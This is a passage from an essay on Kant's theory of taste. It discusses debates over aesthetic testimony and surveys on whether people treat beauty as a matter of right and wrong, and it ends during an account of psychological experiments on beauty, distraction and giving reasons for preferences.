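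Kant has good reason to prefer possible judgments to actual ones, because other people's actual judgments have accidental limits too. Your forty friends may all be the same age, or may have seen the film at a festival with the director in the room. To reach everyone's standpoint, you could ask how the film would strike someone who wasn't tired, didn't mind subtitles and had no stake in its success, rather than add your friends' limits to your own. But people are bad at imagining responses they have never met, so actual verdicts are useful for showing which responses are possible. If nobody tells you that the long silent scenes are funny, it may not occur to you that anyone could laugh at them.

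*Aesthetic Humility* (Matherne 2022) argues that Kant's theory offers a good model of humility, even though he can sound arrogant when he denies that the number of people who agree settles whether something is beautiful. Matherne's earlier paper, *Kant on Aesthetic Autonomy and Common Sense* (2019), says that commentators have paid too much attention to the negative side of autonomy, the rule against relying on other people's word. Autonomy also has a positive side, in which people determine their own judgment and give themselves its law. Matherne thinks common sense makes this possible, and that people acquire common sense through aesthetic education. *Autonomy and Community in Kant's Theory of Taste* similarly argues that full autonomy requires people to engage with the judgments of others.

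If this is right, ignoring your forty friends is not enough to make you autonomous. Someone who has seen only action films may be bored by a slow one out of habit, and would do better to watch more slow films and ask the friends what they noticed. Matherne's reading fits the young poet well, because practice changes his mind. It fits §21 less well, because Kant argues there that people who can share knowledge must already have common sense, which seems to leave little for education to supply. Perhaps everyone has the capacity and education only develops it, but then we need to know how much of it an untrained viewer has.

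### Hopkins: knowledge you may not use

Philosophers now discuss these questions under the name "aesthetic testimony", where testimony means someone's bare word, without reasons or descriptions. Pessimists say that a friend's word alone does not entitle you to believe that a film is beautiful. Optimists say that it does, if you take the usual care about whom to trust. The dispute is mainly about belief, because even optimists accept that a friend's word cannot give you the experience of appreciating the film.

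Hopkins (2011), in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, distinguishes two kinds of pessimism. The first, Unavailability, is the view that you cannot come to know that a film is beautiful from your friends' word. The second, Unusability, is the view that their word may well give you that knowledge, but some further norm forbids you to form the belief on that basis.

Hopkins argues that Unavailability, the view that testimony cannot pass on knowledge about beauty, is hard to defend. If your friends cannot pass on such knowledge because there is none, you have no reason to watch a film and decide for yourself. If they cannot pass it on because people disagree too much for anyone to count as reliable, you should distrust your own verdict as well. Hopkins also thinks testimony could sometimes provide knowledge. If your friends had nearly always been right about films, you could infer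 that they were probably right about this one, just as you might rely on a barometer with a good record.

Unusability has its own difficulty, because it seems strange to refuse knowledge that someone offers you. Hopkins replies that experts do this all the time. A philosopher may think that a colleague is at least as good as she is, and that the colleague's word on some question would give her knowledge, but still work through the arguments because it is her job to settle such questions herself. This example doesn't clearly support Hopkins, because the philosopher may already believe that her colleague is right and still keep working, like a student who has looked up the answer to a problem but wants to find the proof.

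Hopkins considers two norms that might forbid you to rely on your friends:

- **The Acquaintance Principle**, a name he takes from Richard Wollheim: to have a right to an aesthetic belief, you must have experienced the object yourself.
- **The Requirement**: to have a right to an aesthetic belief, you must grasp the aesthetic grounds for it, such as the shape and colours that make a pot beautiful.

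If there were true rules of taste, someone who understood an argument from such a rule might satisfy the Requirement without seeing the pot, but could not satisfy the Acquaintance Principle that way. The film is the reverse case. You have seen it, so you satisfy the Acquaintance Principle as Hopkins words it, but you don't satisfy the Requirement, because you cannot see what makes the film beautiful. Only the Requirement, then, gives you a reason to resist your friends' verdict.

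Hopkins accepts that people may choose a film on a friend's recommendation. They cannot see every film to find out which is best, and choosing at random is risky, so the norm against relying on other people's verdicts does not apply. Once they have seen the film, he thinks the norm applies again and the recommendation should count for nothing. Even a viewer who leaves the cinema undecided should stay undecided, on his view, whereas an optimist would let the friend's opinion decide the matter.

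If Hopkins is right, your forty friends may be offering you knowledge that the film is beautiful, but you still aren't permitted to believe it on their word. Hopkins admits that he could not argue a determined optimist out of the opposite view. He also leaves open why people should obey a norm that forbids relying on others' word in this way.

### Nguyen: the point of judging for yourself

Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, offers an answer to the question Hopkins leaves open. People try to judge works of art correctly, but mainly for the sake of trying. Similarly, a marathon runner tries to reach the finish line but would miss the point by taking a taxi there. Someone who adopts a critic's verdict makes the same mistake. In science and medicine, the correct answer matters more than the activity of finding it, so it makes sense to trust a doctor without understanding all the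 doctor's reasons.

To show that seeing a work for oneself is not enough, Nguyen describes Brandon, who tours museums with an audio guide. Brandon looks at every detail the guide mentions and accepts its verdicts only when he sees the qualities for himself, but he never looks for anything else. Nguyen compares him with Kate, who thinks hard about the films she watches but also confidently judges some she has not seen. Nguyen would accept Brandon's verdicts on particular paintings and reject Kate's on unseen films, but still thinks Kate has a much richer aesthetic life.

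Kant would probably object less to Brandon. As Nguyen notes, Kant does not require people to reach the pleasure on their own, so a guide could lead them to it. Their verdict must still rest on the pleasure they then feel.

Nguyen also explains why other people's dissent can justify doubting your verdict but not replacing it with theirs. Suppose a rap album seems repetitive to you until a musically sensitive friend says it has a subtle groove. If you doubt your verdict, you go back to the album, but if you simply deferred to your friend, you would stop listening. By the same reasoning, you would watch the film again and ask your friends which scenes they admired, and it would hardly matter that there are forty of them. Nguyen makes a similar point about trying to settle a quarrel over the animated film *Paprika* by citing the 83% of critics on the review site Rotten Tomatoes who liked it.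 The figure contains none of the critics' reasons, so it gives neither person anything new to look for.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) points out that people can accept someone else's verdict and still go on to explore the work. A chess player who hears that a position contains a mate in three often looks harder, because they now know there is something definite to find. Similarly, if you believed your friends about the film, you might watch it again with more patience than if you only doubted yourself.

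Nguyen's account also explains less than Kant wanted. It gives you a reason not to defer to others, but it doesn't show that forty friends who disagree with you couldn't prove you wrong. Nguyen thinks people can pass on aesthetic knowledge by testimony, and art historians sometimes ought to rely on it, for instance when tracing how a style spread. Nguyen therefore stays close to Kant's advice about how to judge, but gives up Kant's claim that other people's verdicts prove nothing.

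### The case for taking other people's word

Aaron Meskin defends aesthetic testimony more directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people's word about art could in principle be as good as their word about anything else. In practice it is often worse, because some people are insincere out of snobbery and others lack the education to judge. If your forty friends are honest and know a lot about films, these problems do not apply, and you would have good reason to believe the film is beautiful even though it bored you.

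Optimists can point to cases in which relying on testimony seems natural. For example, most people readily believe that a famous dancer who died before anyone could film her was graceful. Pessimists may reply that this is only a belief about her reputation. Brian Laetz adds that people often ask others for help when their own feelings about a work are mixed, which Hopkins thinks they should not do.

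Pessimists have some evidence from language. It sounds odd to say "*Guernica* is harrowing, but I haven't seen it". Some optimists answer that the belief is fine and only the assertion is misleading, because it suggests that the speaker has seen Picasso's painting. But then adding "I haven't seen it" should remove the oddness, whereas it seems to increase it. Optimists still need to explain why, though an odd sentence is not much evidence that the belief behind it is illegitimate.

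A more serious problem for the optimist is how you came to trust your friends. You cannot check their verdicts against an independent list of beautiful films. Rebecca Wallbank argues that when you agree with someone about what is beautiful, you learn that their taste is like yours, but not that either of you is accurate. If you trust your friends because you have usually liked what they liked, their praise is mainly a prediction that you will like this film too. That prediction was wrong, but since their predictions are usually right, you have reason to suspect that something spoiled your viewing, and to try again. This would account for Kant's asymmetry without a special norm like Hopkins's.

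Simion and Kelp, in *Aesthetic Disagreement, Aesthetic Testimony, and Defeat*, argue that if disagreement can undermine beliefs about beauty, this is a reason to doubt pessimism. A pessimist might reply that evidence can undermine a belief without supporting the opposite one. Learning that a red lamp was shining on a wall removes your reason for thinking the wall is red without giving you a reason to think it is white. Similarly, if forty friends disagree with you about a film, that may show only that your response to it was unreliable.

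The trouble with this reply is that you suspect your own response because so many people responded differently. If they formed their views separately, they probably didn't each have a private reason for enjoying the film. Their pleasure then probably came from something they share, and on Kant's theory a pleasure that comes from shared capacities may be one that everyone ought to feel. So the evidence that casts doubt on your verdict also gives some support to theirs. That support would be much weaker if they had all read the same glowing review.

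Kant can accept this conclusion. Your belief about the film would be a logical judgment, like "All tulips are beautiful", drawn from comparing people's responses. Forty independent witnesses or a score computed from many ratings could support it. But you would not be making a judgment of beauty until you watched the film again and enjoyed it.

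## Surveys of whether people treat beauty as a matter of right and wrong

Kant says that someone who calls a thing beautiful blames those who judge it differently, and that nobody would use the word without having everyone's agreement in mind. His only evidence is his own sense of how people talk. Since 2008, psychologists and philosophers have tested such claims with questionnaires. Most respondents deny that when two people disagree about beauty, one is right and the other wrong.

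### Agathe and Ulrich

In 2012 Cova and Pain, in *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?*, gave thirty people in Paris, with an average age of 22, fifteen short stories about two friends from different cultures, Agathe and Ulrich. In one story the friends are walking in the fields when they hear a nightingale. Agathe exclaims at its beautiful singing, and Ulrich answers that it is definitely not beautiful. The respondents had to choose one of four descriptions:

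1. One friend is right and the other is wrong.
2. The friends are both right.
3. The friends are both wrong.
4. It makes no sense to call either of them right or wrong, and everyone is entitled to an opinion.

Nine of the stories were about beauty in art, nature or people, with examples such as the *Mona Lisa*, Niagara Falls and a photograph of a baby. Three were about facts, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*. The other three were about things that are clearly matters of personal taste, such as whether Brussels sprouts taste good.

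Cova and Pain gave each respondent a point for every choice of the first answer, so scores ran from 0 to 3 for each group of three stories. Scores for the factual stories were high. Average scores for all three kinds of beauty were below the midpoint of 1.5 and did not differ significantly from the scores for sprouts and similar cases. Most people chose the fourth answer for beauty. Another thirty people gave similar answers to stories about whether something, such as a spider or death metal, was ugly. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between beauty and food, but the gap between beauty and fact was large.

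People might care more about a disagreement if it were their own, so Cova and Pain asked twenty more people to think of a work of art they found beautiful and to imagine meeting someone who disagreed. Only two of the twenty (10%) chose the answer that one side was right and the other wrong.

Another possibility is that people notice a standard of taste only when they compare very unequal works, as Hume thought they would with Milton and Ogilby. Cova and Pain cite a 2008 study by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, who asked people whether certain comparisons were true, false or just an opinion or attitude. For "Shakespeare was a better writer than is Dan Brown", 84% chose opinion or attitude. For a similar comparison of Miles Davis with Britney Spears, 96% chose that answer.

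Cova's review *Experimental philosophy of aesthetics* describes how Rabb, Han and colleagues (2020) tried to shift such answers in *Expressivist to the core*. The researchers told participants that one of two works was older or more highly regarded, showed them photographs, or compared a work they liked with one they disliked. None of this made a difference, and participants still treated the comparisons as matters of opinion, about as much as they did preferences between colours.

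### Nineteen countries

In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019) put a version of the last question to 2,392 people in 19 countries, in their own languages, because a few dozen Parisians cannot represent everyone who uses a word for "beautiful". Each person described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Participants then chose one of three answers and said how certain they were.

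| Answer | Share choosing it | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two is correct | 7% | 79% |
| Both are correct | 41% | 87% |
| Neither is correct, because correctness does not apply | 52% | 91% |

The first answer, which Kant's talk of blame would lead us to expect, was the least popular in every region, and the people who chose it were less certain than the rest. Its share ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia, where the respondents were 200 students in India and Indonesia. Even 22% is less than the third that random guessing would produce.

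The regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia 54% said both people were correct, while in South America 69% said correctness did not apply. So respondents around the world mostly rejected the idea that one side must be mistaken, but they disagreed about which of the other two answers was right.

Training in the arts might help people to see that a verdict on beauty can be mistaken. Cova and colleagues did not measure such training, so they used general education as a rough substitute. More educated people chose the first answer less often. People who had decided to specialise in philosophy chose it more often, though only 17% of them did. The number of philosophy courses someone had taken made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the decision to specialise. Cova and colleagues suspect that specialists in aesthetics have mistaken their own attitude for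 common sense.

Critics could object that respondents may have thought nobody is "correct" without good reasons, or that each person was only saying how the thing struck them. If either explanation were right, people should answer in much the same way about a plain matter of fact. To test this, Cova and colleagues gave 214 people in the United States one of two stories. In the first, you say that you think a distant tower is round, and someone tells you he does not think it is. In the second, you say that you find a painting very beautiful, and someone tells you he does not. 70% of those asked about the tower said that one person was correct and the other was not, compared with 13% of those asked about the painting. When the researchers asked who had said something true, the figures were 65% and 12%.

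People answered so differently about the tower that neither explanation can account for the whole result. But 30% did not give the expected answer about it, so some respondents evidently did not understand the question as the researchers meant it.

The wording of the painting story may still have made some difference, since "I find this painting very beautiful" is close to "it is beautiful for me", the phrase Kant calls ridiculous. Cova and colleagues therefore tested the story again on 103 people, using the plain statement "This painting is beautiful". This time 23% said that only one side was correct, nearly twice the earlier share. Ulrich's reply about the nightingale had been just as plain, so subjective wording does not explain the results in Paris.

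### What the answers mean

The philosopher Nick Zangwill, who thinks that ordinary people do treat judgments of beauty as correct or incorrect, objects that the fourth answer in the Paris study combines two claims, that nobody is right or wrong and that everyone is entitled to an opinion. Someone who thinks Ulrich is mistaken about the nightingale but entitled to his opinion has no answer to choose that fits both views. The survey in 19 countries left out the clause about entitlement, and the results hardly changed.

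The suspicion that people call someone "right" only if that person has good reasons also comes from Zangwill. If neither Agathe nor Ulrich can justify a verdict on the nightingale, a respondent might say that neither is right, while believing that one of them has said something true. Cova took this seriously, because in an earlier survey by other researchers only about half the respondents had said that one side must be mistaken about whether Confucius ate soup on his 21st birthday. He wrote a new set of answers that separated the possibilities, and tried them on six disagreements. Four of them are the most useful here:

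| Claim in dispute | One side is right | There is one answer, but nobody can know it | Both are right, depending on the person or situation | Each has part of the truth | There is no fact of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars is smaller than Jupiter | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Caesar ate soup on his 21st birthday | 15% | 46% | 3% | 6% | 31% |
| This hamburger is tasty | 2% | 1% | 62% | 8% | 26% |
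| The *Mona Lisa* is beautiful | 3% | 3% | 41% | 11% | 40% |

As Zangwill suspected, many people distinguish between there being no answer and nobody knowing the answer. But hardly anyone thought that the question of whether the *Mona Lisa* is beautiful has a single answer, known or unknown, and no more people thought so about the painting than about the hamburger.

In the same table, nearly a third of the respondents said there was no fact of the matter about Caesar's soup, although he either ate it or did not. Some of those who gave this answer about the *Mona Lisa* may have been equally careless. Respondents were also less willing to say "it depends on the person" about the painting than about the hamburger. Kant would expect this difference, since he lets people say that a wine is pleasant "for me" but not that something is beautiful "for me". But the difference gives him only slight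 support, because most of those who did not choose that answer for the painting said there was no fact of the matter, and hardly any said that one side was wrong.

Zangwill proposed asking whether one judgment is *better* than the other. When Cova did so, 38% said yes about something beautiful, far more than in the earlier surveys. But 45% said yes about something merely pleasant, which Zangwill had not predicted. Cova concludes that people were mostly siding with their own opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) reports that Cova also asked who had said something true, and 40% answered that only one person had, while 39% answered that both had. The share of people who treat one side as mistaken therefore depends heavily on the question. It has stayed below half in all these versions, but the 7% figure does not measure a fixed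 quantity.

Moss and Bush (2021) make a more general criticism in *Measuring metaaesthetics*, arguing that such studies fail if they misdescribe the philosophical positions or if respondents do not understand them. They are criticizing the study by Rabb and colleagues, which asked whether judgments about art were matters of fact or of opinion. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, a companion paper on surveys about morality, Bush and Moss point out that researchers have used "objective" in at least two senses. It can mean that a claim is true independently of human minds, or that its truth does not vary with the standards of different people.

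Kant himself could not answer accurately if he had to choose between "fact" and "opinion". He thinks that beauty is nothing apart from its relation to someone's feeling, so it depends on minds, but he also thinks that a judgment of beauty holds for everyone.

The word "correct" raises a similar difficulty. On Sánchez Rodríguez's reading, a pure judgment of beauty is neither true nor false, so a Kantian could consistently deny that correctness applies and still demand agreement. The question in all these surveys was who was right, while Kant's claim is that the other person *ought to take pleasure* in the thing. This reply helps only some of Kant's defenders. On the non-moral reading of the "ought", pleasure is the fitting response to a rose, so a person who feels none has fallen short in some way, and it would be natural to say that one side is wrong.

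People seem to think that a judgment of beauty can go wrong in one way Kant describes, when the pleasure behind it has the wrong source. Drugs would be an obvious case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an experiment in which Cova told some respondents that a man judged the Eiffel Tower beautiful because he was high on drugs, and told others that he was sober. Respondents were less likely to call the judgment true if the man was on drugs. James Andow also found in 2022 that people accept that someone can be wrong about beauty, even though they do not think of beauty as an independent fact. Still, people can accept that the drugged man is mistaken without thinking that two sober people must agree.

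### What people do when they disagree

People who say "there's no disputing about taste" still argue over films, follow trusted critics, and laugh at the suggestion that two very unequal writers are equally good. Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, think that the paradox of taste lies in this conflict between what people say about taste and how they act. If so, a survey in which people deny that anyone is wrong confirms the first half of the paradox, what people say, but doesn't test how they act. They compare this conflict to that of the many people who sincerely reject racism but pass over job applicants with names common among Black Americans. A questionnaire about these people's beliefs would give a false picture of how they treat applicants.

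Pietroiusti replies in *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism* that this misdescribes what philosophers have claimed. Zangwill, for example, writes that in many cases we *think* that a judgment of beauty and its opposite cannot both be correct. That sounds like a belief people could report if asked, so the surveys are relevant.

Kant's text gives some support to each side. In §56 he says that people without taste use the saying "everyone has his own taste" to avoid blame, so he knew that people say it and did not take it at face value. But the people he describes in §7 openly criticize those who disagree with them. Someone who did this would probably not tell a researcher that both people in a disagreement about beauty were correct.

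Behaviour is also harder to interpret than Contesi and colleagues suggest. Cova and Pain give the example of friends who hear a pun. Some do not find it funny because they have missed the double meaning, so the others explain it, and everyone laughs. The explanation was worth giving even if nobody thinks there is a correct verdict on puns. Similarly, I might point out a detail in a painting because I want you to enjoy it too. Isenberg describes this kind of criticism, and I can offer it without claiming that you ought to agree.

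Researchers have looked at several habits that seem to reveal a hidden belief in right and wrong taste:

- **Disagreeing.** Cova describes a 2020 study in which Murray asked people to imagine hearing someone call a thing beautiful or ugly, delicious or disgusting, when they thought otherwise. Most were happy to say that they disagreed with the speaker but not that the speaker was incorrect.
- **Distinguishing good taste from bad.** Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz put questions about taste to a representative sample of Americans, most of whom said that they made this distinction. But people also said that it made sense to speak of good and bad taste in food and wine. Kant would not be surprised, since people credit his good host with taste too.
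- **Feeling bad about what one enjoys.** Goffin and Cova asked people about their "guilty pleasures" in 2019. Those who really felt bad were mostly ashamed of what their enjoyment said about them, and their discomfort had little to do with how good they thought the work was.
- **Refusing to take someone's word.** In a 2019 study by Andow, most people thought it was not legitimate to believe that a painting is beautiful because a friend or even an expert had said so.

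The finding about taking someone's word fits Kant's view that each person must judge for themselves. Cova takes it as further evidence that people regard beauty as relative, because if beauty varies from person to person, you can learn little about your own pleasure from an expert's. Andow's first results did not support this explanation, since people who thought beauty was relative were no more suspicious of testimony than others. In a later study, however, he found that beliefs about correctness explained part of the difference between testimony about beauty and testimony about plain facts.

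All four studies also used questionnaires, so researchers asked people about disagreeing or feeling ashamed but did not observe them doing either. Cova says we need more research on why people argue about art, and Contesi and colleagues suggest tracking people's eye movements or having them produce their own sentences. An experiment closer to Kant's claim might show two strangers a painting, let them discover they disagree about it, and record whether either treats the other as having missed something. The same pair could then taste a cheese. If they argued about both in the same way, the arguments about the painting would be poor evidence that judgments of beauty make a special demand for agreement.

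### Evidence about the meaning of a word

Kant claims that nobody would use the word "beautiful" without the thought of everyone's agreement. This claim is partly about meaning, and people can use a word correctly while describing its use badly. English speakers say "a big red ball", not "a red big ball", though few could state the rule. Most would answer wrongly if a survey asked for it, but that wouldn't show that there is no rule. Similarly, a survey that asks who is correct in a disagreement about beauty measures people's theories of their own judgments, which are only indirect evidence of what they claim when they call a rose beautiful.

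But a rule of usage must affect what people say or what sounds wrong to them. "A red big ball", for example, sounds wrong even to people who have no theory of adjectives. If a demand for agreement is part of the meaning of "beautiful", then "it's beautiful, but nobody else need think so" should also sound wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of usage in which Louise McNally and Isidora Stojanovic searched a large collection of British texts and recorded speech. People often say they "find" someone attractive but hardly ever that they "find" someone tall, because the verb suits words that refer to the speaker's own experience. McNally and Stojanovic found that aesthetic adjectives tend not to follow "find", and concluded that such words evaluate a thing without referring to anyone's experience of it.

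This lends some support to Kant's remark that "beautiful for me" is an odd thing to say, but it does not show that speakers demand agreement. Cova and Pain point out that "this ice cream is yummy" also has the form of a statement about the ice cream, yet nobody infers that everyone ought to like it.

### Whether the respondents meant the agreeable

A defender of Kant could say that the people in these surveys were not making judgments of beauty. They may have used "beautiful" loosely for whatever pleased them, as people do when they speak of a beautiful day. Contesi and colleagues make this point, and add that the surveys did not distinguish the beautiful from the agreeable.

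This reply does not fit well with what Kant says about mistakes. In his example, people who mistake the green of a lawn for something beautiful demand agreement about it, though they have no right to. They would have told the researchers that anyone who disagreed was wrong. The respondents who said that both sides were correct made no such demand.

The reply also gives up part of what Kant claimed. In the survey of 19 countries, 93% of people named something "very beautiful" and then declined to say that only one side of a disagreement about it was correct. If they were all reporting the agreeable, most people use the word "beautiful" without any thought of everyone's agreement, which Kant said nobody would do. His defender could still hold that a special kind of judgment demands everyone's agreement, and that the word "beautiful" does not reliably identify it. The question in §36 would then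 arise for anyone who makes such a judgment, even if few people do.

Kant's claim that judgments of beauty demand agreement becomes impossible to test if we decide that a survey respondent was reporting the agreeable only because she did not demand agreement. No answer she gave could then count against Kant. The claim would be true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried," and would not show whether anyone makes such judgments.

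Kant's defender can avoid this, because Kant also describes the pleasure of beauty without mentioning the demand for agreement. The pleasure does not depend on wanting the object, and people feel it in contemplating the object's form. A researcher could use these two features to sort people's pleasures before asking about agreement. Someone might, for example, admire a stranger's garden from a train, with no wish to own or visit it, and also be fond of a certain wine. Contesi and colleagues would instead begin by teaching respondents the difference between the agreeable and the beautiful, but this might teach them to give Kant's answer. It would be fairer to ask about the garden and the wine without using either term. If people were no more likely to think that others ought to enjoy the garden than to think so of the wine, Kant would be wrong about the pleasure itself as well as about how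 people use the word "beautiful".

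## Experiments on thought, pleasure and stated reasons

Kant says the pleasure of beauty comes from free play, while pleasure in the agreeable needs only the senses. If he is right, keeping people's minds busy should reduce their pleasure in a beautiful picture more than their pleasure in a sweet, and psychologists have tested this. They have also asked people why they like something and checked whether the answers could be true, which bears on Kant's view that nobody can state a rule behind a judgment of beauty.

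### Pictures, sweets and a memory task

In 2017 Aenne Brielmann and Denis Pelli of New York University published an experiment called *Beauty Requires Thought*. More than sixty people took part, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Distraction May Make Us Less Able to Appreciate Beauty*. They rated their pleasure while looking at pictures, sucking a sweet or touching a teddy bear, and then said whether they had felt beauty. Participants supplied some of the pictures, which they found "movingly beautiful", and the researchers chose the rest.

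Participants experienced each item twice, once with nothing else to do and once during a memory task. Lab Manager's *Beauty Requires Thought, Neuroscientists Find* describes one version of the task, in which they listened to a string of letters and pressed a button whenever a letter matched the one two places earlier. After hearing K, T, K, for example, they had to press the button and remember the T in case the next letter was also a T.

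Without the task, over 90% of participants called their own pictures "definitely beautiful", Medical News Bulletin reports. In one of the experiments with the task, only 55% did, and their pleasure also fell. Yet the task made little difference to things that people had enjoyed less, according to Neuroscience News' *Beauty Requires Thought*. About 30% of participants said they had definitely felt beauty from the sweet or the teddy bear, according to Medical Xpress' *Beauty requires thought* (2017).

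Brielmann and Pelli concluded that Kant was right to say that beauty requires thought, but wrong to say that sensory pleasures can never be beautiful. Both conclusions depend on whether they measured what Kant was talking about.

The memory task uses up attention, which free play presumably needs, so Kant would expect the task to reduce the pleasure of beauty. Almost anyone with a theory of beauty would expect the same, and people who are listening for repeated letters would probably enjoy a football match less too. Kant's more distinctive prediction is that distraction should not reduce sensory pleasure. Distraction did little to reduce people's pleasure in the sweet, but it also did little to reduce their pleasure in the duller pictures. Perhaps distraction weakens any strong pleasure and has little effect on mild ones. To find out, researchers would need to test a sensory pleasure, such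 as drinking cold water after a long run, that is as intense as the pleasure people got from their favourite pictures.

The favourite pictures are not a clean sample of Kantian beauty either. *Beauty at a glance* (Brielmann, Vale and Pelli, 2017) also let people bring their own pictures, and one participant brought a photograph of her fiancé. She may well have found it movingly beautiful, but her pleasure was hardly the disinterested kind that Kant requires.

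Bluehm (2018), in *Commentary*, adds that Brielmann and Pelli misdescribe Kant. They say free play is between sensation and understanding, but Kant says it is between imagination and understanding. They also trace his two claims to a 1764 essay. In that essay Kant called beauty "agreeable" and said that it charms, and he separated beauty from charm only later.

The result about sweets is weaker than it sounds. Bluehm notes that 37% of participants answered "definitely yes" for beauty when sucking the sweet, and that most of them said it had a personal meaning, such as a childhood memory, so their pleasure didn't come only from the taste. Kant could add that other people don't share those memories, so the participants had no right to demand agreement. He also expected people to misuse the word "beautiful", as they do when they apply it to the green of a lawn. It would count against him if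 someone set aside the memories, attended only to the flavour, and still thought that everyone ought to enjoy it, but nobody asked the participants to try this.

### Whether beauty can survive without thought

Luoto (2017), in a commentary also called *Beauty Requires Thought*, argues that beauty doesn't seem to require thought, since 55% of participants still found their pictures definitely beautiful while distracted. But the memory task did not stop people thinking altogether, and they could have attended to the picture between letters. The experiment therefore shows that distraction reduces the feeling of beauty, though it can't show whether people would still feel it if they couldn't think about the picture at all.

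Luoto also points out that people can judge how attractive a face is after seeing it for a tenth of a second, and that these judgments closely match the ones they make without a time limit. Infants of two or three months look longer at faces that adults find attractive. Bluehm replies that responses to attractive faces involve instinct and desire, so they are not what Kant meant by judgments of beauty. People can also keep thinking about a face after the photograph is gone, so a short exposure does not prove that the judgment took no thought.

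Brielmann, Vale and Pelli tested the effect of time more directly. They had 21 people look at pictures for between one and thirty seconds, and found that the feeling of beauty did not depend on how long the picture stayed up. In a review the following year, described in Neuroscience News' *Beauty is Simpler, and Less Special, Than We Realize*, Brielmann and Pelli wrote that a fraction of a second is enough to feel beauty. This makes it harder to think of free play as slow exploration, but Kant can still say that people keep looking because they already feel the pleasure.

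The review makes a more damaging suggestion, that beauty may be nothing more than very intense pleasure, in which case the beautiful and the agreeable differ only in strength. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) had 757 people rate the beauty of images from a set of 900. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with existing ratings of how pleasant the images were. People who said they had difficulty feeling pleasure also gave somewhat lower ratings to images that others found beautiful. These findings support the view, which Kant shares, that beauty requires pleasure. They don't show that every intense pleasure is beautiful, and a set of photographs is a poor test of that claim because it leaves out pleasures such as eating, sex and scratching an itch.

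### Later studies of distraction

Other researchers have had mixed results with different tasks. Bara, Binney and Ramsey (2023), in *Investigating the role of working memory resources across aesthetic and non-aesthetic judgements*, mention a 2021 study by Che and colleagues in which a demanding second task slowed judgments of beauty but not of liking. That is roughly what Kant would predict. But in a 2013 study by Mullennix and colleagues, a second task did not affect aesthetic ratings.

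Bara and colleagues tested whether distraction interferes with aesthetic judgments more than with other judgments, which the earlier experiments had not examined. They ran three experiments, each with about a hundred people, and registered their plans in advance. In the first, participants memorised either one letter or six, then saw two paintings for two seconds and chose the more aesthetically pleasing one. In another part of the experiment, they chose the painting that suggested more movement. Remembering six letters slowed both kinds of choice by about the same amount. The results were similar when photographs replaced the paintings, and when participants memorised images instead of letters.

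People seem to need working memory to judge paintings aesthetically, but they also need it to judge whether a painted horse looks as if it is galloping. If "thought" means working memory, judgments of beauty are not special in requiring thought. However, the experiment measured speed, not pleasure, and making a forced choice within two seconds is not much like contemplating a painting.

In *Beauty and the busy mind*, Weigand and Jacobsen (2021) followed 115 students in Hamburg through two weeks of daily life. An app prompted them twelve times a day to say whether they had had an aesthetic experience, how much they had savoured it and how busy they had been. The odds of an aesthetic experience were about 40% lower for each extra point on a seven-point scale of busyness. Students also savoured the experience less when they were doing something else at the time, but the more demanding that other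 task was, the more they savoured it. Weigand and Jacobsen suggest that only very appealing things can distract people from hard work. Busy students may also have spent less time near anything beautiful, so the study can't show that mental load made aesthetic experiences rarer.

### What people say beauty feels like

In ten online experiments reported in *Beauty, the feeling* (Brielmann, Nuzzo and Pelli, 2021), 851 people in the United States, Britain and India rated pictures, music or memories on features that philosophers and psychologists have connected with beauty. Beauty ratings of pictures and music rose most with how far people thought the thing was beautiful to everyone, how much pleasure they felt, and how much they wanted the experience to continue. The researchers also scored what seven philosophers had said about eleven of the features, and Kant's claims matched the participants'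 ratings best, with a correlation of 0.74.

These results support Kant less than they appear to, because the feature closest to his main claim isn't specific to beauty. When 90 other people described a memory of intense relief, their belief that it would be a relief to everyone was as strong as the belief, among people remembering beauty, that the thing would be beautiful to everyone. Yet someone relieved to find a lost passport doesn't demand that anybody else feel relieved. The question also asked whether others *would* find the thing beautiful, not whether they ought to, and I can expect everybody to love a sunset without blaming a person who doesn't. This wording may explain why the answers look so different from the ones Cova reviews, in which few people say that one side of a disagreement about beauty is right.

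Freedom from desire was not among the six features the researchers listed as most typical of intense beauty, although people felt it more in memories of beauty than in memories of relief. The memories of beauty were mostly active and social, such as a family holiday, and rarely mentioned art. Kant would have to count many of them as mixtures of the beautiful, the agreeable and affection for other people. Another result fits his account better, as a little over half of the participants believed that some object is beautiful to everyone, and most of those who did named something in nature, often a flower or the sky.

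### Giving reasons for a preference

People who like a painting can usually say why. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people base such explanations on their ideas about what would plausibly cause a response like theirs, not on observing their own minds (abstract quoted in the online essay *The limits of introspection*). Wilson then studied how trying to explain a preference affects it.

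Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings correlated only 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who just tasted. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion, here the ratings of students who had taken the courses.

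Agreement with experts is a poor measure of whether a preference is good. If the experts prefer one jam and I prefer another, I lose nothing by eating mine. Kant would say the same, since jam is a clear case of the agreeable. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, raise this objection to the jam study and measure participants' own later satisfaction instead of their agreement with experts.

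Researchers showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were reproductions of a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home. About three and a half weeks later, a researcher telephoned each woman to ask whether she had put her poster up, whether she would keep it and how much she liked it.

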